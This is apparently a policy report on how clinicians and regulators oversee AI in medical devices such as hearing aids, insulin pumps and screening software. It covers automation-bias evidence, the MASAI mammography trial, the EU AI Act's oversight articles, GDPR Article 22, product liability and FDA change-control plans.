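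Better software doesn't necessarily improve review. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with high-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI. It also cites evidence that people discount AI advice when it is right.

Having clinicians approve every insulin pump dose could do harm even if they had the time. If the algorithm usually calculates doses better than the clinician, a clinician who changes some of them will probably make the average dose worse. Clinicians add more by providing information the algorithm lacks, such as that a patient has just started a steroid, which raises blood glucose.

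### What an override rate can't tell

Clinicians often override automated alerts, meaning that they dismiss the alert and carry on. A high override rate may be the right response to bad alerts, even though it looks like carelessness.

The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, is a good example. Sánchez summarizes an outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Together with its false-alarm rate among patients without sepsis (17%), these figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 stays:

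- 66 patients have sepsis. The model flags 22 of them and misses 44.
- 934 patients do not have sepsis. The model flags 159 of them.

A reviewer who judged every alert correctly would override 159 of the 181, or 88%. A reviewer who dismissed 159 at random would have the same override rate but would dismiss about 19 of the 22 real cases, so a hospital that tracked only the rate couldn't tell the two reviewers apart. Neither reviewer would help the 44 patients whom the model never flagged. The hospitals had used the model routinely without noticing how badly it performed, because each clinician saw one alert about one patient at a time.

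A low override rate is also a poor guide, because accepting too many automated decisions can do harm. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious-disease care, cites a study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall. In another, clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. Cardiac clinics that turn off repeated alerts from implants reduce their workload, but they also need to know how many of the remaining alerts deserve action.

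### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

A reviewer has to know the task well enough to notice a mistake, and may lose that ability if software does the work every day. The main evidence is a 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centers. During a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspected ones on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies done without AI, and compared those from the three months before the centers introduced such a system with those from the three months after.

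According to Sánchez, the 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Medical Economics treats the loss of skill among endoscopists as already documented.

Sánchez is more cautious, calling the finding an early signal, and found no other direct evidence. The study was not randomized, so a change in the patients, a seasonal effect or a longer trend could explain the drop. The mix of patients is a particular concern because a center that has AI must choose which procedures to do without it. If doctors reserved the AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate in the remaining patients would fall even if the doctors had lost no skill. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts.

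Even if the whole drop was a loss of skill, the AI could still be worth using. In two randomized trials of similar systems, with 685 and 1,058 patients, AI raised the detection rate by 14.4 and 8.8 points. If a center gains 8.8 points when the AI is on and loses 6 when it is off, it will find more adenomas overall unless the AI is off in about 60% or more of procedures. But neither trial measured whether fewer patients developed cancer.

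Audiologists used to program a hearing aid's compression themselves, and they could lose that skill too. Someone who has never set compression by hand may be less able to recognize a bad setting. The Polish study is weak evidence for this, because finding an adenoma on a moving image is a very different skill from judging a compression setting.

### Breast screening, where review worked

The strongest evidence in favor of clinician review comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial in which radiologists did less review. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by Transpara, a neural network that gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with a low or intermediate score and two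 read those with a high score, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans went to a single reader. If the rest went to two, every 100 women would need 90 + (10 × 2) = 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer. The trial measured a 44% reduction.

The final results appeared in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the women for two years to find "interval cancers", those that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round. The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis of the same trial:

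| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and that those in the AI group were less often large or aggressive. The difference in number could be due to chance, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial's limit for an acceptable result was 20% more, so it shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but does not prove that it was better.

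Screening detected 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 in the following two years. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later, and others might never have caused harm, which would make their detection overdiagnosis. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI is consistent with the experiments with planted errors. Its radiologists may well have missed cancers that the AI scored low, since only one person read those scans and the AI might not have marked anything, but the gains across the whole program outweighed any such losses. The AI's marks were also easy to check, because the radiologist could look at the marked spot. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to software more when its output is hard to verify. Checking a chatbot's diagnosis,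 for example, takes almost as much work as making one.

Other screening studies support the Swedish result. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in a Korean program where one radiologist reads each scan, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, while AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

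ScreenTrustCAD also tested AI as a third reader. The radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results, so it could not influence their first reading. Any scan with a high enough AI score then went to a joint discussion, even if both radiologists had judged it normal, and the AI could still influence that discussion.

### Help from the screen, the training and the clock

Changing what reviewers see can help them detect errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of them deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy score with a traffic-light signal. The score was the average rating from three language models. The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval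 1.4 to 13.9).

The case-by-case cue shows the doctor which recommendations to doubt, which a general warning about AI can't do. Because other models do the rating, it also avoids a weakness in the proposal to send a clinician only the recommendations the software is unsure about. All three models could still make the same mistake and give a green light to a wrong recommendation. The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

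There is less evidence for training. All the doctors in this trial and in both Pakistani trials had AI training, so the trials can't show how well they would have done without it. In the trial with planted errors, 20 hours of training were not enough to protect the doctors. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, based on research across industries, that neither training nor holding people accountable seems to solve over-reliance.

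Preston and colleagues discuss "ambient scribes", software that drafts a note from a recorded consultation for the doctor to correct. Hospitals buy it to save time, which puts pressure on doctors to check the notes quickly. Doctors who leave the checking until evening must also remember what each patient said. Preston and colleagues therefore want organizations to decide when review happens, how long it may take and what information the reviewer has. In the MASAI trial, radiologists had far fewer scans to read, which may have helped them concentrate, but the trial did not separate that effect from the AI's.

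### Green's case against oversight rules

If reviewers miss many errors, a rule that requires review may do more harm than no rule. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) makes this argument about software that public agencies use for high-stakes decisions. When critics worry that an algorithm is inaccurate, biased or inflexible, lawmakers require a person to oversee it, which reassures people enough that the agency can adopt the algorithm with less scrutiny. But the overseer can't correct the flaws, so the harm continues, and the agency can avoid responsibility for it.

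Something similar could happen with a hearing aid. Suppose a manufacturer learns that its scene classifier misreads restaurants too often. Instead of retraining the classifier, it tells audiologists to review each wearer's usage log. The log shows hours of use and program choice but not misread scenes, so the review can't find the fault. But the risk file now lists the review as a control, and if a wearer complains, the manufacturer can ask why the audiologist missed the problem. ISO 14971 partly guards against this by ranking instructions as the weakest kind of control.

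Blame may well fall on the clinician. Sánchez explains that a doctor could be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring a correct one. Sánchez also cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) share Green's concern but respond by testing oversight instead of abandoning it. The EU's AI Act expects overseers to remain aware of automation bias. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that they had been told about it, but not to find out whether they catch errors. Langer and colleagues describe a more demanding test, in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers count how many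 bad outputs they detect. They concede that such tests are expensive and that the results may not apply elsewhere.

MASAI shows that people working with an algorithm can do better than people without one, so Green's argument is too sweeping if it implies that oversight never works. But the Swedish researchers tested whether their arrangement was safe on more than 100,000 women, and few oversight rules require such a test.

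Removing the reviewer would also have a downside, for example for the two children whose insulin pumps were stuck at their maximum dose. Green's objection is strongest where reviewers see only what the software shows them and can't change much, like the audiologist with the log, and much weaker where they have their own evidence and the power to act on it.

### From one diagnosis to hundreds of adjustments

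None of these experiments tested how clinicians review a device that adjusts itself all day. The closest ones involve drug doses. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug for the next hour, in 16 separate trials. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose insulin doses first alone, then with an AI's recommendation, and then with an explanation, which in ten cases was deliberately faulty. Both experiments test one dose at a time, so errors cannot build up over hundreds of doses.

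Automation bias would probably be worse than in the experiments if clinicians had to approve every adjustment. Typically, 30% to 50% of the planted advice in the experiments was wrong, so participants had many chances to become suspicious. A reviewer who sees 288 doses a day, nearly all of them reasonable, has little reason to keep looking closely.

The errors may also be too small to see. Suppose a pump gives 5% too much insulin every time, and a clinician's own estimate of the right dose is typically off by 20% in either direction. No single dose will look wrong. But if software compared all 288 doses in a day with independent estimates that were just as rough, the uncertainty in the average would be only

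20% ÷ √288 ≈ 1.2%,

and an excess of 5% would stand out. (This is optimistic, because someone who misjudges a patient's needs in the morning will probably misjudge them in the same way all day.) A summary can therefore expose an error that individual review would miss, even with a perfectly attentive reviewer.

Periodic review also gives clinicians evidence about outcomes, which the experiments did not. Radiologists in Dratsch's study had only the scan and the suggestion, but a clinician with two weeks of pump data can see what happened to the patient's glucose after the doses. This evidence helps show whether the doses were right, though it is not completely independent of the pump's decisions, because the pump and the chart rely on the same sensor.

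A hearing-aid log doesn't show whether the wearer could follow the conversation, so it has no equivalent of the glucose trace. An audiologist who reviews only the log is in a similar position to the radiologists in Dratsch's study, or a worse one, because the radiologists at least had the scan. The audiologist also has to ask the wearer how well the hearing aid worked in conversation.

In the 2026 meta-analysis, having the person and the software do different parts of a job was associated with better results, which is more encouraging for these devices. A brain stimulator divides the work in roughly this way, since the clinician sets the range and the device chooses the current within it. In most of the experiments, however, the software and the person worked on the same decision and the person had the final say. Few of the tasks covered resemble the control of an implant.

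Researchers could test periodic review in the way Langer and colleagues describe. They could plant an outdated base rate in some real pump and stimulator reports and a current stuck at its limit in others, then mix these with ordinary reports. If 20 clinicians read 50 reports each, and one report in ten contained an error, the clinicians would have 100 chances to catch one. The researchers could then give half of the clinicians reports that flag long periods at a limit, and see whether those clinicians start to miss the errors that aren't flagged.

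## European law: must a person oversee each automatic adjustment?

In June 2024, SVDGV, an association of German digital health companies, asked the federal economics ministry to explain Article 14 of the EU's new AI Act, which requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. In *Exemplary application of the EU AI Act to medical device use cases* (2024), the association asked whether a person had to oversee each use of a system or only the system in general. Its examples did not include hearing aids, but the answer matters for them because nobody could sell an aid that analyzes its surroundings 700 times a second if a person had to oversee every analysis.

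The companies had practical reasons for asking. One of their four examples was an app from Ada Health that asks people about their symptoms and suggests possible causes. People use it at home with no professional present, and SVDGV pointed out that a phone app typically has no separate screen for an expert to watch. It was also unclear whether someone must supervise software that analyzes a scan before the doctor opens the file, or whether reviewing the result is enough. Interrupting some systems halfway could itself be dangerous.

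The wording of Article 14 fits oversight of the system better than a check of each output. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer. The article won't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The first paragraph requires the manufacturer, which the Act calls the "provider", to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. A system can meet this requirement even on days when nobody intervenes.

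Under the second paragraph, oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the manufacturer has met the Act's other requirements. It must cover both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

The third paragraph ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The manufacturer can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Since built-in measures can be enough, the Act doesn't always require a professional to act after the sale.

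The fourth paragraph lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behavior;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

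The fourth ability comes closest to individual review because it applies to "any particular situation". However, it allows the overseer to reject an output and does not require them to inspect every one. A hearing-aid wearer already has much of this power through the volume control and the program button. Overriding a device can change later sound or insulin doses, but it cannot undo those already delivered.

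The last ability requires deciding what a safe state is. For a hearing aid, it might be a plain program with the neural network off. Switching the aid off entirely could be less safe if the wearer is crossing a road. The experiments with planted errors suggest that being aware of automation bias gives little protection against it.

The fifth paragraph is the best evidence that the others don't require individual review. It covers AI that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control. This suggests that the legislators stated the requirement explicitly when they wanted a check of each result, and they did so only for this use, not for medical devices.

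However, the first paragraph calls for effective oversight "during the period in which they are in use". A hearing aid is in use all day, so a clinic that looks at a log every six months is hardly overseeing it during that period. This is mainly a reason for the manufacturer to give the wearer good controls and to build in limits that work at all times. A clinician asked to approve 288 insulin doses a day would be overseeing the device during use, but probably not effectively.

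### Who oversees a device at home

Article 26 requires deployers of a high-risk system to follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the system may present a risk, they must suspend its use and notify the manufacturer and the authorities. Deployers may organize their own staff as they choose, and none of these duties requires them to approve each output.

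A hospital that reads mammograms with AI is a deployer. The woman with the 44 dB loss is not one when she wears her aids at dinner, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. EU device law has a broader term, "user", which includes lay people. MDCG (2025), a set of answers from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its AI Board, warns against treating the two terms as equivalent. The woman is therefore a user under device law but has no duties under Article 26.

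Her audiologist's clinic is a deployer of the fitting software if that software contains high-risk AI, since staff use it in their work. It is less clear whether the clinic also "uses" the scene classifier in her aids after she has gone home. The clinic chose the aids, set them up and may be able to change them remotely. But she decides when to wear them, and the clinic can't see what the classifier is doing or stop it. On balance, she seems to be the one using the classifier. The argument for calling the clinic a deployer of it would be stronger if the clinic received daily data and alerts, as clinics do from heart implants.

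A care home could also be a deployer. Suppose a nurse puts in a resident's hearing aids each morning and selects the program because the resident has dementia. The nurse does this as part of a job, so the use is not purely personal. Someone at the home might therefore have to learn what the automatic program can and can't do.

Where there is no deployer, oversight depends on what the manufacturer built into the device and told the wearer. In that case, Article 26 adds no requirements to the audiology provider's judgement of whether the device suits the wearer. National professional rules and the ordinary duty of care govern that judgement.

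### What the joint guidance adds

MDCG came closest to answering the German companies a year after their letter. Under question 18, it explains that oversight should match the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use. It also describes built-in limits that the system cannot override. A hearing aid's output limit fits that description well. It can be called human oversight because a person chose the limit beforehand and the software has to stay within it, even though no person acts when a truck goes by.

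In its answer to Question 19, MDCG accepts that oversight can be part of a manufacturer's existing risk controls, such as a "stop" button, and puts the controls in the same order as ISO 14971. A manufacturer can therefore address oversight in the risk file it already keeps.

The example in the answer is robotic surgery. A surgeon may watch the robot and be able to override it to some degree, but the software should not allow intervention in critical parts of a highly autonomous operation if this would leave the patient at risk. Stopping the robot halfway through closing an artery could do more harm than letting it continue. The same reasoning would apply to an implanted defibrillator that used AI, because a button that let a frightened patient cancel every shock could be fatal.

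MDCG does not state outright that a device may act without a person reviewing each output. Its answer to question 18 also calls for designs that allow human intervention in "critical" decisions, but does not define "critical". An insulin dose for someone whose glucose is falling could easily qualify. The two groups say their answers are not legally binding, and they do not speak for the European Commission. In *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which may clarify when a person must review outputs.

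### Whether a sound classifier is high-risk

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk AI systems, so a hearing-aid manufacturer first has to work out whether it has one. The Act defines an AI system as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output. Such a system "may" adapt after release but doesn't have to, so a locked neural network can qualify. Software that only follows rules written by people generally doesn't qualify.

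AI in a medical device is high-risk if it is either a regulated product itself or a safety component of one, and if the device needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organization that checks products before sale.

Hearing aids meet the first condition. Under Rule 9 of the Medical Device Regulation, an active device that treats a patient by delivering energy, including sound, normally belongs in class IIa, the second-lowest of the four main classes. All class IIa devices need a notified body. A table in the MDCG guidance marks AI devices in this class as high-risk, and the law firm Taylor Wessing says AI-enabled devices that need a notified body are automatically classified as high-risk.

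The second condition is harder to apply to a scene classifier, which is only one part of the aid. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat AI as a product in its own right if the company markets it independently, it has its own intended purpose, and product law regulates it directly. Ada's symptom app meets these criteria, but a classifier that comes only as part of a hearing aid probably doesn't, so it would meet the second condition only if it is a safety component.

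The EU narrowed the term "safety component" in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for user assistance, performance optimization, automation or convenience, in ways unrelated to safety, does not count. But if a failure of the AI would endanger health and safety, it is a safety component whatever its purpose.

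A manufacturer would say its classifier makes speech clearer and listening more comfortable, which is not a safety function. The dispute would be about what happens when the classifier fails. In the Commission's draft, failure includes misclassification that leads to a hazardous decision, and harm includes temporary loss of a body function. Inconvenience, slightly worse service and purely theoretical dangers don't count. A smart thermostat that learns a household's routine normally falls outside the definition, because a mistake only makes the house cold. Software that times the closing of lift doors is covered because a mistake can injure someone, even if the company only meant to make the lift efficient.

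A hearing aid falls between the two. When the man's aid misread a passing truck, his output limit kept it from getting any louder than it would have without the mistake. If that limit is right for him and the classifier can't change it, the manufacturer can argue that a misreading causes discomfort at worst. The argument would fail if the classifier could raise the limit. A separate output limit would therefore protect the wearer and help keep the classifier out of the high-risk category.

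But the limit only deals with sound that is too loud. Noise reduction might mistake a car horn or a smoke alarm for background noise and turn it down. How real this danger is depends on how much the aid can suppress such sounds, which the manufacturer can measure. A manufacturer that hasn't measured this would have a weak case for calling its network a convenience feature.

The results for other devices are somewhat surprising:

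| Device | Probably an AI system? | Device class | Would Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing aid with a neural-network classifier | Yes | IIa | Only if the classifier is a safety component, or the whole aid counts as the AI system |
| Automated insulin pump with a fixed formula | Probably not | III | Probably not |
| Automated insulin pump with a trained dosing model | Yes | III | Yes |
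| Pacemaker with fixed rules | No | III | No |

Device law puts closed-loop systems and active implants in Class III, the highest risk class, whether or not they use AI. Article 14 may cover a network that filters out restaurant noise but not a pump that follows a formula, even though the pump can kill its user. This makes some sense if the Act's purpose is to deal with problems specific to AI, such as drift. But patients can't use whether Article 14 applies to judge how closely regulators have examined a device.

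### August 2028, if nothing changes first

The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028. The new paragraphs on safety components apply from the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, a company that lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A hearing aid launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without complying with Article 14, and its manufacturer would have a reason to put off a major software improvement.

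One cause of the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the EU's harmonized standards is presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

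The classification guidelines are also unfinished. The Commission published its draft on May 19, 2026, before the narrower definition became law, and extended the consultation to July 23. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final guidelines won't be binding either, but national authorities will probably start from them. An example involving a hearing aid or another wearable device would therefore help manufacturers a good deal.

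### When an adjustment is a decision about a person

The AI Act leaves in force Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, it applies to decisions made by fixed rules as well as by machine learning.

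The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan. A lender refused the person a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the person would have no useful remedy, since the lender often can't explain the score and the agency could deny having decided anything. The Court also read Article 22 as a ban with exceptions, which protects people even if they don't object.

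The judgment gave "decision" a broad meaning, so a device's adjustment might count as one, but it must also have a significant effect. An extra 6 dB for the length of a street is far from significant. One insulin dose usually has a small effect too, but a day's doses together can put someone in hospital, and a court might well consider them together.

It must also be clear who is making the decision and whose data it uses. The law is about organizations that handle personal data, so it fits poorly with a hearing aid that processes sound internally and sends nothing to anyone. It fits better with a cloud service that stores a wearer's volume changes and calculates new settings from them.

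If Article 22 applies to a pump, the company has to rely on one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has given explicit consent. The rule is stricter for health data, which includes glucose readings and audiograms. A contract is not enough for such data, and the company needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. In practice, a pump company would ask for consent when the user sets up the pump.

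Even then, nobody would have to review each dose. A user who has consented can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a person to intervene. These rights would be pointless for a single dose, because the pump would calculate the next one before anyone could respond. They could be useful when a maximum dose no longer suits the user, as with the two children whose pumps stayed at their limit.

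Article 22 may matter more for software that decides who gets to see a clinician. Suppose a program ranks a clinic's 500 hearing-aid wearers by their usage logs, and staff offer appointments to the top 50 without looking at the rest. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities list access to health services as an example of a significant effect. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the ranking itself could count as the decision, even though a receptionist sends the invitations. The other 450 might then be entitled to have a person look at their case. A clinic that introduces review by exception should therefore let patients ask for a review, which would also help those whose problems don't show up in a log.

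### Liability for software that changes after sale

Neither law provides compensation for people injured by a device. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does, for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether or not it uses AI.

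Suppose a man buys hearing aids in 2027, and an update a year later accidentally disables the output limit and damages his hearing. Under the old rules, the manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the aids on the market. The new directive removes this defense if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates, or if the manufacturer failed to supply an update necessary for safety.

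When a court decides whether a product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, the directive also requires it to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer whose hearing aid gradually learned to make sounds dangerously loud could not escape liability just by showing that the software was harmless when it left the factory.

It is hard for a patient to prove what a neural network did. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Good logs of a device's automatic functions will help the manufacturer answer such a claim.

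The liability rules partly address Ben Green's worry that a company could use a human overseer to avoid responsibility. If a defective hearing aid injures a wearer and the audiologist also fails to notice the defect, the manufacturer still owes the wearer full compensation. National law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the clinic. It also determines whether the wearer can sue the clinic for negligence.

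The directive will offer little help with the most common hearing aid problems. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data. A wearer who misses half of what people say because the noise reduction is too strong has no obvious claim, unless this affects their health seriously enough for a doctor to diagnose.

The directive also doesn't guarantee compensation when a manufacturer is insolvent, as the German Medical Association (2026) points out. Current EU device law requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for claims. This rule followed the scandal over defective PIP breast implants, in which patients in France received compensation because French law required insurance, but the policy did not cover patients elsewhere. The Commission now proposes to delete the EU rule, as part of a revision of device law that would also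 change who has to ensure human oversight.

### One law for medical devices, or two

An AI-based medical device currently falls under both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the Act, including Articles 14 and 26, does not apply directly to products in Section B. The Commission would only have to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when writing detailed rules for AI devices under device law.

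Manufacturers had asked for something similar. Taylor Wessing reports that MedTech Europe, the industry's European association, and its German counterpart BVMed wanted a single route to compliance, through device law alone. Their case is reasonable. Device law already requires risk management, clinical evidence, clear instructions and monitoring after sale. A company that has to prove the same thing under two laws spends money on paperwork that it could have spent on testing. The second law's benefit to safety is also uncertain while most of its standards don't exist.

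Manufacturers can combine some of the work of complying with the AI Act and device law, which reduces the burden. MDCG explains that they can use one set of technical documents for both, add the AI requirements to their existing quality system, and have the conformity assessment follow the procedure in device law. Supporters of the AI Act can also point out that device law does not explicitly deal with risks specific to AI.

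The German Medical Association's main objection is that hospitals would lose their duty as deployers to assign trained people to oversight, because Article 26 would no longer apply and device law has no concept of a deployer. The Commission would only have to take into account the requirements in one section of the AI Act, which contains Article 14 but not Article 26. The association wants the Commission to "include" those requirements instead and add deployers' duties, and it wants no change until the replacement rules are in force. It argues that doctors are responsible for the whole course of diagnosis and treatment and can't delegate this to AI. This argument is good when applied to software that recommends a diagnosis, but less helpful for a hearing aid, because no doctor is involved in the adjustments.

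The industry and the doctors are arguing partly about different articles. The industry has the better case on Article 14, because device law already requires risk control and MDCG itself treats oversight as a form of it. The doctors' case is stronger on Article 26, since nothing in device law replaces that article.

The July 2026 amendments roughly follow this line. In negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to put AI requirements into the laws for each kind of product, while the Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep both laws for medical devices. The Council's position prevailed, according to MedTech Europe, and only machinery moved to Section B. As a compromise, the Commission has until August 2, 2027 to identify AI Act requirements that it can limit because product law gives equal or better protection. These can include Article 14 but not Article 26.

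The argument has moved to the revision of device law. On December 3, 2026, the Parliament's health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report, the committee wants to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write rules suited to AI devices. It also wants healthcare institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, which would meet part of the doctors' objection. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organizations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in independent checks, though manufacturers also have a commercial interest in avoiding them.

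The full Parliament expects to vote between December 14 and 17, and can then begin negotiating with the Council. If the Commission's original proposal became law before August 2028, Article 14 would never apply directly to a hearing aid.

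## Rules in the United States and Australia

American device law has no general counterpart to Article 14. The FDA reviews many devices before sale and can approve planned changes in the same review, but it rarely requires a clinician to check what a device does for a patient from moment to moment. Australia's device regulator works much the same way.

### Devices that measure the patient and respond

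In September 2023 the FDA published *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, its main guidance on devices that measure something in the patient's body and use the result to adjust treatment automatically. These devices may use a fixed formula or a trained model.

The FDA wants manufacturers to plan for bad signals, for the delay between a dose and its effect, and for patients who respond unusually. For example, suppose an intensive care pump gives a drug that raises blood pressure and is set to a target reading of 70. If the line to the pressure sensor kinks, the reading could fall to 50 while the patient's pressure is still 70. The pump would then give more of the drug, and the real pressure would climb while the reading stayed low. The FDA also recommends a fallback mode, a simpler way for the device to keep working when it can't rely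 on the closed loop. The pump in this example might return to its last steady rate and sound an alarm.

The FDA recognizes that staff may lose track of what an automated device is doing, so it wants manufacturers to design displays, alarms and training that help them take over. A nurse in intensive care can take over within a minute. At home the patient may be asleep, so the fallback has to be safe without anyone's help. The Omnipod insulin pump, for example, returns to its programmed rate when sensor readings stop.

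The guidance is not binding, and it doesn't recommend that a clinician approve each adjustment. An adaptive brain stimulator fits the description well, but a hearing aid probably isn't covered because it responds to sound and measures nothing in the wearer's body.

### Apple's plan for future changes

A manufacturer that wants to change the rules a device follows may need new permission from the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets it get that permission in advance. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022 for devices of any kind, and the FDA explained in 2025 guidance what a plan for an AI device should contain. Apple's hearing aid software for AirPods has such a plan, although the FDA's summary does not describe Apple's fitting formula as machine learning.

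The first part of a plan describes each change specifically enough to test, such as "up to 3 dB more gain" (an invented example) rather than "better sound". According to the summary reproduced by Innolitics, Apple may change the maximum gain, widen the range of frequencies that the software amplifies, and add programs for particular environments. The plan limits each change, but the summary doesn't give the limits or specify whether the wearer or the software would choose the program.

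The AirPods' maximum output in testing was 105.9 dB, about 11 dB below the federal ceiling for over-the-counter aids of this type. They could therefore become louder, but the ceiling still applies after any planned change.

The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will develop and test each change, what result counts as a pass, and how it will deliver the update. For a trained model, this includes how the company will collect new data, retrain the model and keep the test data separate. Apple must check that the software meets both its old and new requirements, then test whether the changed version is as safe and effective as the one the FDA authorized. The summary doesn't mention a new trial with wearers.

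The third part, the impact assessment, compares the benefits and risks of the device with and without each change. It should also consider the changes together, because more gain and a wider frequency range, for example, might each be harmless alone but make an earbud whistle when combined. The public summary doesn't describe Apple's impact assessment. FDA's order requires any plan for this type of software to document the risks of the changes and how the company will reduce them, so an analysis must exist, but outsiders can't judge how good it is.

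The labelling must mention the plan, describe the planned changes and include a version history so that wearers can find out about the changes. Apple will publish new instructions on its website and in its Health app. If Apple departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, federal law requires a new submission before it releases the change.

No audiologist has a role in any of this. An update that improves the average wearer's hearing could make the sound too sharp for some people, who would have to notice the problem and adjust the sliders themselves. The FDA approves the test in advance, and the company then decides whether its own software has passed.

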